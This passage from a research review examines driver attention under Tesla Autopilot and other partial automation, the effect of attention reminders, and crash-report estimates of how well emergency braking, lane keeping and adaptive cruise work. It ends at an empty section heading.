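In two later MIT papers, *Driver-initiated Tesla Autopilot disengagements in naturalistic driving* (2020) and *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (2021), Morando, Gershon and colleagues studied drivers around the moment they chose to switch Autopilot off. In the 2021 paper, they reported that drivers looked at the road less before switching it off than afterwards. According to Electrek, that paper drew on the same recording programme that Fridman had led, so a different pool of drivers probably doesn't explain why its findings sound much less reassuring than his.

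The 2021 paper covers 290 highway disengagements, all "non-critical", meaning no emergency prompted them. Morando and colleagues built a statistical model of how long each glance lasted and where the driver looked next. With Autopilot on, drivers looked away from the road for longer at a time and made fewer off-road glances that help with driving, such as mirror checks. Their most frequent and longest off-road glances were downwards or towards the centre of the dashboard, and were unrelated to driving.

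Of these downward and central glances, 22 percent lasted more than two seconds. In manual driving, 4 percent did, according to Cars.com's *Tesla Drivers More Distracted With Autopilot Engaged, Study Finds*. (The article wrongly describes the 290 disengagements as 290 people.) Morando and colleagues found that glances ahead were about the same length with Autopilot on or off, so drivers did not offset the long looks down with longer looks at the road.

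Some glances inside the car are part of supervision, because a Tesla displays the lanes and vehicles that Autopilot has detected. In the Model S and Model X, which Electrek says were in the programme, this display is on the instrument panel behind the wheel. A driver looking at the central touchscreen was therefore probably not checking Autopilot, but could have been looking at the map.

The comparison could be biased in either direction. The manual driving came just after the driver took over, often presumably to change lanes or leave the highway, when anyone would watch the road more closely than usual. This would exaggerate the effect of Autopilot. The Autopilot driving came just before the driver decided to take over, when she may already have been paying more attention, which would hide some of the effect. Dunn and colleagues' matched clips of owners avoided both problems and showed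 an effect in the same direction. Together, the two results are good evidence that experienced users look away more when using partial automation.

### Selective attention or complacency

Drivers can look away from the road more and still respond well to tricky situations if they look away mostly when the road is undemanding. A driver might look at the touchscreen on an empty stretch and look up when traffic thickens or a bend approaches. Suppose the road is demanding 5 percent of the time, and she looks ahead for 90 percent of that time and 60 percent of the rest. She would look ahead about 62 percent of the time overall, and that average wouldn't show how attentive she was when the road was demanding. Morando and colleagues would then record many long glances away from the road, while Fridman and colleagues would still record timely takeovers.

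There is some evidence that drivers adjust in this way. In *A Reference Model for Driver Attention in Automation*, Morando studied drivers using ACC and a lane keeping aid and found that their glances were closely tied to the driving context, including whether they were following another car and how light it was.

But this works only for hazards that give some warning. Construction signs and distant brake lights prompt a driver to look up. When a van changes lanes and uncovers a stopped car, she has no warning until the car is visible, and she might have been looking at the touchscreen for two seconds by then. If, for illustration, she looked away 35 percent of the time with Autopilot on and 25 percent without it, she would be 40 percent more likely to be looking elsewhere when a sudden hazard appeared. Drivers can also crash while looking ahead, like the test-track drivers who saw a stationary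 car and still hit it.

The two readings predict different behavior. A driver who adjusts to the road would look ahead more before a foreseeable hazard, even with Autopilot on. A complacent driver's glances would stay much the same whatever the road conditions, and she would look up only when the car or the danger forced her to.

To tell them apart, researchers would have to start from hazards rather than from disengagements. They could search the forward video and sensor data for every hard-braking lead vehicle, sudden cut-in and stationary obstacle, without knowing what the driver did. They would then check where the driver was looking in the seconds before each hazard and how soon she responded, and compare this with her behaviour in similar hazards while driving manually. *Takeover Context Matters* (Yang, McKerral and colleagues, 2023) characterised the situations in which drivers took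 over from Autopilot and from General Motors' Super Cruise. The sample for this test would also have to include hazards that Autopilot handled while the driver did nothing.

In a simulator, the experimenter places the hazards and can count every miss. Inside Science describes an experiment by the psychologist Eric Greenlee and colleagues in which people monitored a simulated automated car. Participants detected about 80 percent of hazards at the start of the drive and only 50 percent by the end. Bainbridge would predict this decline, and a sample of disengagements might never reveal it. But a simulator is duller than a motorway, and nobody in it can get hurt. People also tire when they drive by hand, so part of the decline may not be due to automation.

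Disengagements initiated by the car are another useful test, since the driver doesn't choose when they happen. Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2023) studied them on real roads with a system that allows hands-free driving. The conference version, *Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, measured how 14 drivers' glances and control of the car changed from moment to moment. But because the car starts the handover, these events can't show how soon a driver would notice a hazard that the car had missed.

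A third approach starts from dangerous events. *Real-World Use of Automated Driving Systems and Their Consequences* (2020) followed 50 people driving their own cars for 12 months and found that 47 of 235 safety-critical events, or 20 percent, involved the use of automation. Whether that is high depends on how much of their driving was automated. If they used automation for 35 percent of their miles, as MIT's drivers did, it was involved in fewer events than its share of miles would predict. If they used it for 10 percent, it was involved in twice as many. Even a low share could reflect the use of automation on easier roads.

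## Attention reminders, gaze cameras and shared steering

If frequent mistakes kept the Autopilot drivers in MIT's study alert, a more reliable system needs another way to hold drivers' attention. Most carmakers use reminders, which alert the driver when the car finds no sign that she is paying attention. Some designs also leave part of the steering to her, which gives her a reason to watch the road.

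### How a car checks on its driver

No production car can measure what a driver is thinking, so these systems check her hands or her eyes. The simplest method is a torque sensor, which measures twisting force on the steering wheel. The software treats extra force as a sign that the driver is holding the wheel, because it usually comes from a hand. But the sensor can't detect a hand that rests on the wheel without turning it, and it can't distinguish a knee from a hand. In interviews for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, some Tesla users said that Autopilot had switched itself off while they were supervising it.

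Capacitive sensors in the steering wheel detect the touch of a resting hand, but the driver may still be reading her phone. A camera can follow her head or eyes instead. It needs a clear view, which sunglasses can block, and it can't show whether she has understood what she is looking at.

When the car detects no sign of attention, it usually starts with a mild alert, because a loud one could annoy the driver or startle her into swerving. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025) studied how new drivers adapted to the alerts in a 2020 Tesla Model 3. At that time, Autopilot monitored the driver through steering torque rather than the cabin camera.

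The car first showed a small picture of hands on a wheel, a written instruction to turn the wheel slightly, and a flashing blue light. These appeared silently on the central touchscreen, so a driver looking at her phone could miss them. This stage lasted up to about 15 seconds, long enough to travel more than a quarter of a mile at 65 miles per hour. The hands then turned red and the car sounded a tone, followed by two tones. In the last stage, the tone became continuous, the car slowed, and Autopilot locked the driver out for the rest of the trip. The car sometimes skipped stages.

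Before the lockout, the driver could stop the sequence by nudging the wheel, turning a dial on it or pressing a stalk, all without looking at the road.

### Fourteen people new to Autopilot

The IIHS and MIT study followed 14 drivers, 12 of them men, for a month. None had used partial driving automation before, and each had about 90 minutes of training. They drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders, about one every three miles. All but 72 reminders ended at the silent first stage.

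The drivers' behaviour changed as they learned the sequence:

| Measure | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of a first-stage reminder | 3.45 seconds | 3.08 seconds |
| Time to put a hand back on the wheel | 2.77 seconds | 2.81 seconds |
| Reminders that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

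Drivers became quicker at stopping the reminders, but no quicker at putting a hand back on the wheel. This is possible because many already had a hand on the wheel and only needed to nudge it or turn the dial. Drivers who took their hands off again after a reminder did so about a second sooner in week 4 than in week 1. Around first-stage reminders, the share of time drivers spent on activities unrelated to driving also rose by 9 percentage points. Mueller and colleagues concluded that drivers had learned how long they could do something else before the alerts became serious.

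It is less clear that the drivers spent less time watching the road. Over the month, glances down or over the shoulder rose by 9 percentage points around first-stage reminders, but glances at the touchscreen fell by 8, so the time spent looking at the road can't have changed much. The analysis also covered only the reminders and the ten seconds on either side, so a driver who learned to nudge the wheel before a reminder appeared could read her phone without it showing up in the data. But a rise in reminders doesn't prove that attention fell, because about half of them went to people who already had a hand on the wheel.

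The reminders also distracted drivers. Drivers looked at the road about 77 percent of the time before a first-stage reminder and 56 percent during it. The drop was mostly due to drivers looking at the touchscreen to see what they needed to do. A sound, or a reminder near the driver's view of the road, might avoid some of this distraction.

Lockouts were more common than the researchers expected. Four drivers had 16 between them, nine in the first week and only one in the last. The decline suggests that losing Autopilot for the rest of a trip deters drivers, but one driver had 12 of the lockouts, so it may mostly reflect how that person learned. Annotators could see the driver's hands in nine cases. In eight of them, a hand was on the wheel when the first reminder appeared, so holding the wheel did not ensure that the driver answered the reminder in time.

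### Volvo drivers over four weeks

Lennox and colleagues describe the small study of Pilot Assist, which found the same pattern of adaptation in a different car. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) recorded how often people took both hands off the wheel, used a phone or operated the car's electronics. According to PropertyCasualty360 (2020), ten people drove a Land Rover with ACC and another ten drove a Volvo with ACC and Pilot Assist, which adds lane centring.

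At first, drivers showed these signs of disengagement about as often with automation as without it. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that after a month, they were more than twice as likely to show them while using Pilot Assist as they had been at the beginning. ACC alone had a smaller effect. This supports the guess that people stay more attentive when they still have to steer, but the groups were too small, and their cars too different, to confirm it.

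Ian Reagan, who led the study, also told reporters that drivers had become more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as in manual driving. The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Study Underlines the Perils of Driver Disengagement* (2020) quotes the figure. People rarely let go of a wheel they are using to steer, so even occasional hands-free driving would produce a large ratio. The figure is better evidence that drivers trusted the steering than that they had stopped watching the road.

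A follow-up study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), might have shown whether better reminders help. Its 29 volunteers drove Volvos during a period when the cars received two software updates, first to the lane centring and then to the reminders. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes how three groups behaved: one before the updates, one between them and one after both. All three ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with Pilot Assist than when driving manually.

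The first two groups became more distracted during the month, but the third did not. The third group was already distracted for more than 30 percent of its time with Pilot Assist at the start, so it had less room to get worse. The researchers had also begun recruiting only people who drove a lot on highways. Reagan said they could not attribute the differences to the software.

In an IIHS survey, regular users of Super Cruise, ProPILOT Assist and Autopilot also said they were more likely to eat or text with the system on, according to CBT News' *Many drivers using partially automated vehicles treat them as fully self-driving*. According to Mueller and colleagues, the 2024 journal version found that many users considered reminders only mildly annoying but disliked lockouts much more. That would give drivers good reason to tolerate the first reminder and answer it before it escalated, as the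 14 Tesla drivers did.

### Seeing an obstacle and hitting it

None of these studies had a group that drove without reminders, but *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, by Volvo researchers, did. In its first test-track experiment, 30 drivers supervised a car that drove itself for half an hour. They were told to watch it but got no reminders. Eleven looked away for more than eight seconds at least once, and one was asleep when an obstacle appeared, though the car braked by itself. In the second experiment, 16 drivers got fuller instructions and a reminder after looking away for 3.4 seconds, and none looked away for as long as eight seconds. The fuller instructions may explain some of the improvement, but it is hard to doubt that the reminders helped.

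The second and third experiments, with 76 drivers in all, tested whether people who were looking at the road would act. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) analysed these drivers in more detail in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*. Each driver followed a robot-controlled car at up to 70 kilometres per hour. After half an hour, they came over a crest and could see either a garbage bag or an inflatable car in the lane about 11 seconds ahead. The lead car then hid the object until swerving around it, which left the driver about three seconds to respond. The test car neither braked nor warned the driver.

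All but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds, yet 21 hit the object. None of the 21 braked, only about half began to steer, and about a third never put a hand on the wheel.

Requiring drivers to hold the wheel had no apparent benefit. Nine of the 30 drivers with this requirement crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 without it. Sixteen of the 46 had less training, and leaving them out gives a fairer comparison of 9 in 30 with 7 in 30. With groups this small, the requirement could still have moderately raised or lowered the crash rate.

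Drivers' expectations seem to have mattered more. After the test, drivers rated how much they had trusted the car to handle the obstacle. All 21 who crashed were among the 46 with high trust, even though the researchers had told everyone that the car had limitations and that they might have to intervene. None of the 26 with low trust crashed. But drivers who had just crashed had a reason to say they had trusted the car, so the ratings may exaggerate the relationship between trust and crashing.

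The test was also artificial. The participants were Volvo employees, there was no other traffic, and two of the five people who hit the bag in the second experiment said they had deliberately not intervened. A bag on a test track isn't very frightening, but 8 of the 30 drivers who met the inflatable car hit it too, so the bag's harmlessness can't explain the whole result. No group drove manually, but it is hard to believe that a quarter of people steering for themselves would have hit the car.

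A driver who isn't looking at the road can't respond to a hazard she hasn't seen, but one who is looking may be waiting for the car to respond. Gaze over a longer period was more informative. An analysis of the same drivers by Tivesten and others, cited by Pipkorn and colleagues, found that about 70 percent of those who crashed had looked at the road unusually little during the preceding half hour. Drivers who stared fixedly ahead or answered reminders slowly were also at greater risk. A camera might therefore be good at identifying drivers who are no longer supervising the car, even though it can't show that the others are ready to intervene.

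*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study that included manual driving, supports the same conclusion. Drivers first looked at most hazards about as early with automation as without it, but they began to steer or brake later and had less time left before a collision. Findings that drivers still notice things are therefore only partly reassuring, because noticing an odd object is different from deciding that they have to brake for it. One such finding comes from IIHS's test with a large pink teddy bear, which InsideEVs took as a sign that partial automation can make people more attentive.

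### Showing drivers what the car has missed

If drivers fail to act because they expect the car to, showing them that it won't might help. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this for silent failures, in which the car misses a hazard and gives no warning. They split 48 drivers in a simulator into four groups, three of which saw images projected over the view of the road. One group saw coloured boxes around everything the car had detected, another saw the car's planned path and stopping distance, and a third saw both. The fourth group had no display.

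Each driver met six hazards, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. The displays didn't sound an alarm, since a car can't warn about something it hasn't detected. The driver had to notice that the pedestrian had no box around him, or that the car's planned path ran through him. The boxes improved drivers' awareness of the situation the most, and the researchers' analysis suggests that this awareness led to better takeovers.

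Showing the planned path increased trust the most, which might not be desirable, since the drivers who crashed on the Volvo track tended to trust the car more. The study also had only 12 drivers for each display, all aged 23 to 42, and six failures in one session would lead drivers to expect more. A driver who has seen correct boxes for months might stop checking them, and the boxes could even draw her attention away from the road. In another simulator study, *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (Cai, Demir and colleagues, 2026), people spent long periods looking at an in-car tablet while the car drove. Projecting the boxes onto the road ahead partly avoids this problem.

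### Steering with the driver

A driver using lane centring may want to move slightly left to give a lorry more room. In some cars, turning the wheel switches lane centring off, and she has to turn it back on. In a car with shared steering, the system gives way while she steers and resumes when she relaxes her grip.

Automation that switches off whenever the driver steers discourages her from making small corrections. She may also let go of the wheel after forgetting to switch the system back on. Shared steering lets her correct the car as often as she likes, so she stays in practice and can act on what she sees. But responsibility is less clear, and she may not know how much of the steering she is doing at a given moment.

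The evidence for shared steering is mostly indirect. Drivers who borrowed cars from Virginia Tech had to keep steering because the cars generally couldn't hold the middle of the lane, and they did not become much more distracted. Pipkorn and colleagues similarly suggest that drivers will steer more and trust the system less if its lane keeping is imprecise. Imprecise steering is also a hazard, so it would be odd to build it in deliberately. Shared steering might keep drivers involved without that hazard.

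In the test-track experiment, drivers held the wheel but the car did all the steering. Holding the wheel didn't prevent crashes, but the experiment did not test whether sharing the steering would have kept drivers ready to act. The type of hazard may matter too. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an experiment by Llaneras and others (2017) in which drivers who had ignored visual reminders then had to hold the wheel. This led to more successful responses when the car silently drifted out of its lane. A hand on the wheel can resist a drift almost by reflex, whereas avoiding a stopped car requires the driver to realise that the automation won't avoid it.

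A more radical approach is to let the driver drive and use the gaze camera to decide when she needs help. De Winter and colleagues tested such a system in a simulator. When the driver was distracted, it turned on automated driving as a backup without telling her, to discourage over-reliance. In this design the automation protects the driver instead of needing her supervision, so the camera no longer has to prompt her to pay attention.

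### Ratings and rules

IIHS began rating the safeguards in partial driving automation in March 2024. It tested 14 systems from nine carmakers, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla, Rivals Get Low Marks for Automated-Driving Technology* (2024). Krisher (2024) reported in *Tesla rated 'poor' in automated driving safety test* that only one system, from Lexus, earned an "acceptable" rating and that Tesla's were among those rated "poor". Most systems did too little to check that drivers were paying attention and did not respond strongly enough when they weren't.

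These ratings are based on a system's design, not its users' crash rates. The studies of adaptation support part of the reasoning behind the ratings, because drivers did respond to escalating alerts and lockouts, but the studies don't show that cars with better ratings have fewer crashes.

Regulators now require some systems to check drivers' eyes as well as their hands. The 2017 European rules that Pipkorn and colleagues describe allow 15 seconds with hands off the wheel before a visual warning and 30 seconds before an audible one. UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024, also requires newer systems to monitor whether the driver is looking away. Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, gives credit for both driver monitoring and steering that works with the driver. Credit for shared steering is useful because a camera would have detected almost no problem with the Volvo drivers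 in the two seconds before they crashed.

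## Emergency braking and lane keeping in police crash reports

Reminders and gaze cameras are for drivers whose job is to supervise the car. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) and lane keeping assistance are protective automation, so they don't give drivers that job. AEB is also easier to study in crash data than partial driving automation, because millions of cars have it and it is nearly always on.

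*Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) is the largest study of these systems. It was published in November by the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers pool data with NHTSA. Nine carmakers, which together sell more than 80 percent of new cars and light trucks in the United States, listed the factory-fitted safety systems on 98 million vehicles. MITRE, the non-profit that runs the partnership, matched these vehicles to police reports of 21.2 million crashes in 16 states and found 7.7 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023 that had been in crashes.

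The carmakers have an interest in the outcome, and MITRE did the analysis at the partners' direction. MITRE (2025) reports that the Department of Transportation and NHTSA funded that year's phase. PARTS pools the data so that no one can tell how a particular carmaker's system performed. The partners did publish the unflattering lane results, which is somewhat reassuring.

### Counting crashes instead of miles

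Because police reports often lack mileage, PARTS used quasi-induced exposure. For AEB, the relevant crashes are those in which a car rear-ends another vehicle, and the control crashes are those in which another vehicle rear-ends the car. A car's own AEB should have little effect on the control crashes, and a car driven twice as far should have about twice as many of them.

Suppose equipped cars drive $M_1$ miles and unequipped cars drive $M_0$. Other vehicles hit both groups from behind at the same rate *c* per mile. Unequipped cars hit the vehicle ahead at rate *s*, and AEB multiplies that rate by *r*. The equipped cars then have $S_1 = rsM_1$ relevant crashes and $C_1 = cM_1$ control crashes, and the unequipped cars have $S_0 = sM_0$ and $C_0 = cM_0$. The unknown miles cancel:

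$$\frac{S_1/C_1}{S_0/C_0} = \frac{rs/c}{s/c} = r.$$

The effectiveness of the system is the share of relevant crashes it prevents:

$$E = 1 - \frac{S_1/C_1}{S_0/C_0}.$$

An example with invented numbers:

| | Hit the vehicle ahead (*S*) | Hit from behind (*C*) | *S*/*C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AEB | 120 | 300 | 0.4 |
| Without AEB | 200 | 250 | 0.8 |

Here the effectiveness is 1 − 0.4/0.8, or 50 percent. Comparing 120 crashes with 200 would give only 40 percent, because it leaves out the control crashes, which indicate that the equipped cars drove about 20 percent further.

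The method assumes that the two groups would have had the same ratio of relevant to control crashes if neither had AEB. This could be false if careful drivers are more likely to buy AEB. If the equipped drivers in the example would have had a ratio of 0.7 without AEB, it prevented only 43 percent of their relevant crashes. The estimate is also wrong if AEB affects how often other vehicles hit the car from behind, perhaps by braking hard for no reason. If AEB caused 30 of the 300 control crashes, the correct ratio for the equipped cars would be 120/270, and the true effectiveness would be 44 percent.

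In *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025), PARTS checked whether AEB affects control crashes, using odometer readings that carmakers supplied for 8.6 million small SUVs and pickups. Per mile, vehicles with AEB were hit from behind 6 percent less often than those without it (95 percent interval 1 to 10 percent), so needless braking doesn't seem to cause many rear-end crashes overall. If anything, this difference makes quasi-induced exposure slightly underestimate AEB's benefit, turning a true 50 percent reduction into about 47 percent. The two methods gave similar estimates, 50 percent using mileage and 48 percent using control crashes.

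This check is less informative about careful owners because the mileage data did not include drivers' ages or where they drove. The 6 percent might even be a sign that owners differ, since people who leave longer gaps can brake more gently and may be hit less often.

In its main studies, PARTS adjusted for many such differences, including the driver's age and sex, alcohol, weather, speed limit, vehicle type and model year. The raw counts in its *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness* (January 2025) imply that AEB prevented 58 percent of relevant crashes. Adjustment reduced this to 49 percent. Unmeasured differences between drivers could reduce it further, but it is implausible that they explain the whole effect, because drivers with AEB would then have to be about half as likely to hit the vehicle ahead for reasons unrelated to AEB.

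### Automatic braking roughly halves rear-end crashes

The November study estimated these reductions in crashes where the car hit the vehicle ahead:

| Crashes | Reduction with AEB | 95% interval | 2015–2017 models | 2021–2023 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 49.1% | 48.5–49.7% | 45.5% | 51.6% |
| Moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8–56.8% | 49.1% | 58.5% |
| Fatal or serious injury | 41.8% | 36.2–46.9% | 36.1% | 44.3% |

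The intervals are narrow because there were over half a million relevant crashes, but they account only for chance, not for differences between drivers that PARTS couldn't measure.

AEB can reduce injuries even when it doesn't prevent a crash, because braking late still lowers the impact speed. PARTS couldn't separate crashes that AEB prevented from crashes it made milder. But dividing the first two results (0.447 by 0.509) suggests that crashes that did happen were about 12 percent less likely to cause a moderate or worse injury if the car had AEB.

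The same calculation for fatal or serious injuries gives a figure 14 percent higher with AEB. The figure is higher because AEB prevents a smaller share of the worst crashes, so they make up more of those that remain, not because AEB makes crashes more severe. PARTS suggests that many of the worst crashes involve very high speeds or impaired drivers, which AEB isn't designed to handle.

The increase across model years is less certain than the overall effect. For all crashes, the increase is statistically significant, but the executive summary gives it as 44 to 53 percent, which differs from the detailed results in the table. The table is more likely to be right, because its figures nearly match the 46 and 52 percent that PARTS reported in January. For fatal or serious injuries, the increase could be due to chance. For moderate or worse injuries, the November study contradicts itself about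 whether the increase is significant.

Few of the newest cars lack AEB, which also makes comparison difficult. PARTS assumed that the 2015 to 2019 trend among unequipped cars continued, and subtracted it from the results for later models. If cars became safer more quickly after 2019 for reasons other than AEB, the method would overstate AEB's benefit.

AEB's effect also varied with the driver and the road. AEB prevented 52.3 percent of relevant crashes for drivers under 25 but only 35.3 percent for those aged 75 and over. It worked less well in the dark, on curves and in bad weather, and when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle, bus or large truck. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) found a similar pattern by a different method. Cars with AEB made up a larger share of striking vehicles than expected on curves, on ice or snow, and among older drivers. Poor grip and limited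 sensors may explain the results on ice and snow. AEB might help young drivers more because they make more of the mistakes it can correct, but this is a guess.

These estimates already include any rear-end crashes that happen because drivers watch the road less when they expect the car to brake for them. AEB still prevented about half of rear-end crashes, so this complacency can't be cancelling out most of its benefit. The estimates would miss other kinds of crashes caused by complacency, such as a distracted driver running a red light. PARTS found no sign that AEB was more or less effective for drivers whom the police had recorded as distracted, though police records of distraction are often incomplete.

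Some of AEB's apparent benefit may come from drivers who heard a warning and braked themselves. Every car with AEB in the study also had forward collision warning, which alerts the driver to a vehicle ahead but does not brake. In *Analysis of the Field Effectiveness of General Motors Production Active Safety*, Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues (2019) estimated that a camera-based warning alone prevented 21 percent of these crashes in General Motors (GM) cars, compared with 46 percent for AEB and the warning together.

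Automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists has a much smaller measured effect. PARTS estimated that it prevented 8.5 percent of crashes that injured them (interval 3.6 to 13.2 percent).

### Small effects from lane systems

PARTS compared cars with no lane systems to cars with one of three combinations: lane departure warning alone, warning plus lane keeping assistance, or both of these plus lane centring. Lane departure warning only alerts the driver when the car drifts. The comparison covered crashes in which a single vehicle left the road.

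| Systems on the car | Reduction, all crashes | Reduction, moderate or worse injury |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 2% (−0.5 to 4.7%) | 5% (−0.7 to 9.4%) |
| Warning and lane keeping | 5.3% (3.1 to 7.4%) | 9.2% (5.1 to 13.2%) |
| Warning, lane keeping and lane centring | 4.4% (1.3 to 7.4%) | 10.6% (4.9 to 15.9%) |

The warning alone had no significant effect. Only the combination of all three systems had a significant effect on fatal or serious injuries, reducing them by 12 percent, with an interval of 0.9 to 21.2 percent.

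These small results depend heavily on the statistical adjustment. Cars with warning and lane keeping appeared to have 32 percent fewer relevant crashes in the raw counts from the January PARTS study, but 5 percent fewer after adjustment. Most of the apparent benefit therefore came from differences in the cars, their drivers and the roads they used. An unmeasured difference much smaller than the ones PARTS removed could erase or double the remaining 5 percent.

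The control crashes are also less suitable here. Cars tend to leave the road in rural areas with high speed limits, whereas rear-end crashes are more common where there is traffic. Someone who drives mostly in a city will often be at risk of being hit from behind but will rarely run off the road, whatever equipment her car has. The PARTS mileage study estimated a 13 percent reduction in crashes per mile for cars with lane keeping, with or without lane centring, but the interval was too wide to settle the matter, extending from a 25 percent increase to a 40 percent reduction.

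Adding lane centring made no detectable difference. This is weak evidence about partial driving automation, because of dilution and because PARTS didn't know which cars combined lane centring with ACC. Studies of Nissan and BMW cars address that combination more directly. In November, PARTS found no significant difference between speed limits in how much cars with lane centring benefited. Its January analysis, which didn't take account of seat belts and elderly passengers, had found that these cars benefited least on roads with the highest speed limits, where drivers are most likely to use lane centring. That could have been a sign of harm.

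### GM cars in the Michigan studies

In May 2026, UMTRI, the University of Michigan's transportation research institute, published results for about 12 million GM vehicles from model years 2020 to 2024. UMTRI matched the vehicles to more than 700,000 police-reported crashes in 18 states and also used quasi-induced exposure. Automatic emergency braking reduced rear-end striking crashes with moderate or worse injury by 57 percent, and lane keeping assistance reduced road departures with such injuries by 14 percent. The equivalent PARTS figures were 55.3 and 9.2 percent.

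The studies are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. GM is one of the nine carmakers that supplied PARTS with data, and the model years overlap. Two UMTRI researchers advised PARTS, and Susan Owen of GM, who discussed the Michigan results in GM (2026), co-chaired the PARTS methodology group. If quasi-induced exposure exaggerates the benefit of AEB because careful people buy it, both estimates will be too high.

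GM also has a stake in the Michigan work. It supplied each vehicle's equipment list, and CollisionWeek's *GM-UMTRI Study Finds Advanced Driver Assistance Features Cut Injury Crashes* (2026) says UMTRI has produced the series for GM. GM sponsored the 2019 study in the series, and two of its four authors worked for the company. UMTRI describes its 2026 estimates as independent. GM's involvement is unlikely to explain the AEB figure, because PARTS found similar results with data from nine carmakers.

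The two projects' estimates differ much more for pedestrian braking. UMTRI estimated that GM's system reduced injury crashes by 35 percent, about four times the PARTS figure. GM's system may be better than average, and UMTRI looked only at newer cars. PARTS also estimated larger reductions for newer models, but it had too few crashes to be sure that the systems had improved.

Earlier studies had found AEB more effective than lane systems. Leslie and colleagues analyzed 123,377 matched crash records for GM cars from model years 2013 to 2017. They estimated that lane departure warning reduced lane-departure crashes by 10 percent, or by 20 percent when the car also had lane keeping assistance. These figures are higher than the later PARTS estimates, but the cars and crash definitions differed.

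Leslie and colleagues also summarise a 2017 study of insurance claims for GM cars by the Highway Loss Data Institute, an IIHS affiliate. They list forward collision warnings and AEB among the systems associated with significantly fewer claims, but not lane departure warning. The institute's data didn't show how each crash happened, so it had to count all claims, and a modest reduction in one type of crash could easily have gone undetected. IIHS studies of police reports, which could isolate the relevant crashes, found a benefit from lane departure warning.

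### Why steering help prevents less

Drivers often switch lane systems off. Leslie and colleagues cite large studies of data sent from GM cars, which suggest that drivers used lane departure warning much less than the forward systems. Road or weather conditions can also make lane keeping assistance unavailable. For both reasons, the PARTS estimates understate the effect of lane systems when they are working.

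This probably explains only part of the gap between lane keeping and AEB. By the dilution formula, if lane keeping prevented half of road departures while it was on, a measured reduction of 5.3 percent would mean it was on for only about a tenth of the driving, weighted by risk. If it were on half the time, the same reduction would mean it prevented only about 11 percent of departures while on.

Leslie and colleagues contrast the brief "nudge" of lane keeping with the harder, more sustained intervention of AEB. AEB ends the immediate danger when it stops the car short of a stationary vehicle, but a sleeping driver steered back from the edge of the road by lane keeping is still asleep and may soon drift again. Late braking also reduces the speed of an impact it doesn't prevent, while a nudge too weak to keep the car on the road may achieve very little.

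Many cars also leave the road for reasons that lane keeping can't correct. A driver may enter a bend too fast, skid on ice or swerve around an animal, and PARTS counted these crashes together with those caused by drifting. By contrast, earlier or harder braking would help in most rear-end crashes. PARTS left out crashes in which a car drifted into another vehicle, because the police data didn't show which one had left its lane. Lane keeping may prevent some of these, including head-on crashes, so its total benefit could be larger than estimated.

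It is also possible that lane keeping prevents more crashes than it appears to, but causes others by encouraging drivers to pay less attention. PARTS couldn't observe attention, so it can't rule this out. However, lane departure warning, which leaves all the steering to the driver and so gives her less reason to relax, had an even smaller estimated benefit. Complacency is therefore unlikely to be the main reason lane systems prevent so few crashes.

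## Adaptive cruise and lane centring in Nissan and BMW cars

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) and lane centring work continuously, so they might keep a driver out of situations that a late intervention by AEB or lane keeping assistance can't fix. By Bainbridge's argument, they might also make the driver slower to respond when something goes wrong. Crash records rarely separate these effects from those of AEB, because cars with partial driving automation usually have AEB too. For some models, though, Nissan and BMW told researchers which systems each car had.

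### What a longer gap is worth

The case for ACC is mostly about following distance. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, a study of crash records for IIHS, cites several simulator experiments and field tests, including one that NHTSA published in 2005 and the European euroFOT trial of 2012. Drivers using ACC in these studies left longer gaps, tailgated less, and braked harshly and changed lanes less often.

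A longer gap gives a driver more time to react. Suppose she is following a van at speed *v* with a gap of *T* seconds, so the van is *vT* metres ahead. The van brakes hard, and *t* seconds later she brakes equally hard. From the moment each starts braking, the two vehicles need the same distance to stop. The only difference is the distance she covers before reacting, *vt*, so she avoids the van if

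$$vt < vT, \quad \text{or simply} \quad t < T.$$

The gap in seconds is therefore the longest she can take to react without hitting the van, whatever her speed. If she is driving at 65 miles per hour (29 metres per second) with a one-second gap and takes 1.5 seconds to react, she will hit the van. She will be closing on it at about 23 miles per hour if both vehicles slow by 7 metres per second every second. With a gap of 1.8 seconds, she would stop about 9 metres short.

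ACC may also start braking before the driver does. But if it doesn't brake hard enough, the additional 0.8 seconds will help only if using ACC has slowed her reaction by less than that. A two-second look at the touchscreen, like those Morando and colleagues recorded among Autopilot drivers, would use up either gap.

The field tests may also overstate how much ACC changes driving. Drivers tend to switch it on in easy traffic, when they would leave longer gaps anyway. Some of the change is probably real, because ACC's default settings leave a longer gap than most people do, according to IIHS's *Adaptive cruise control spurs drivers to speed* (2021). But drivers can choose a shorter setting.

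### Faster driving with ACC

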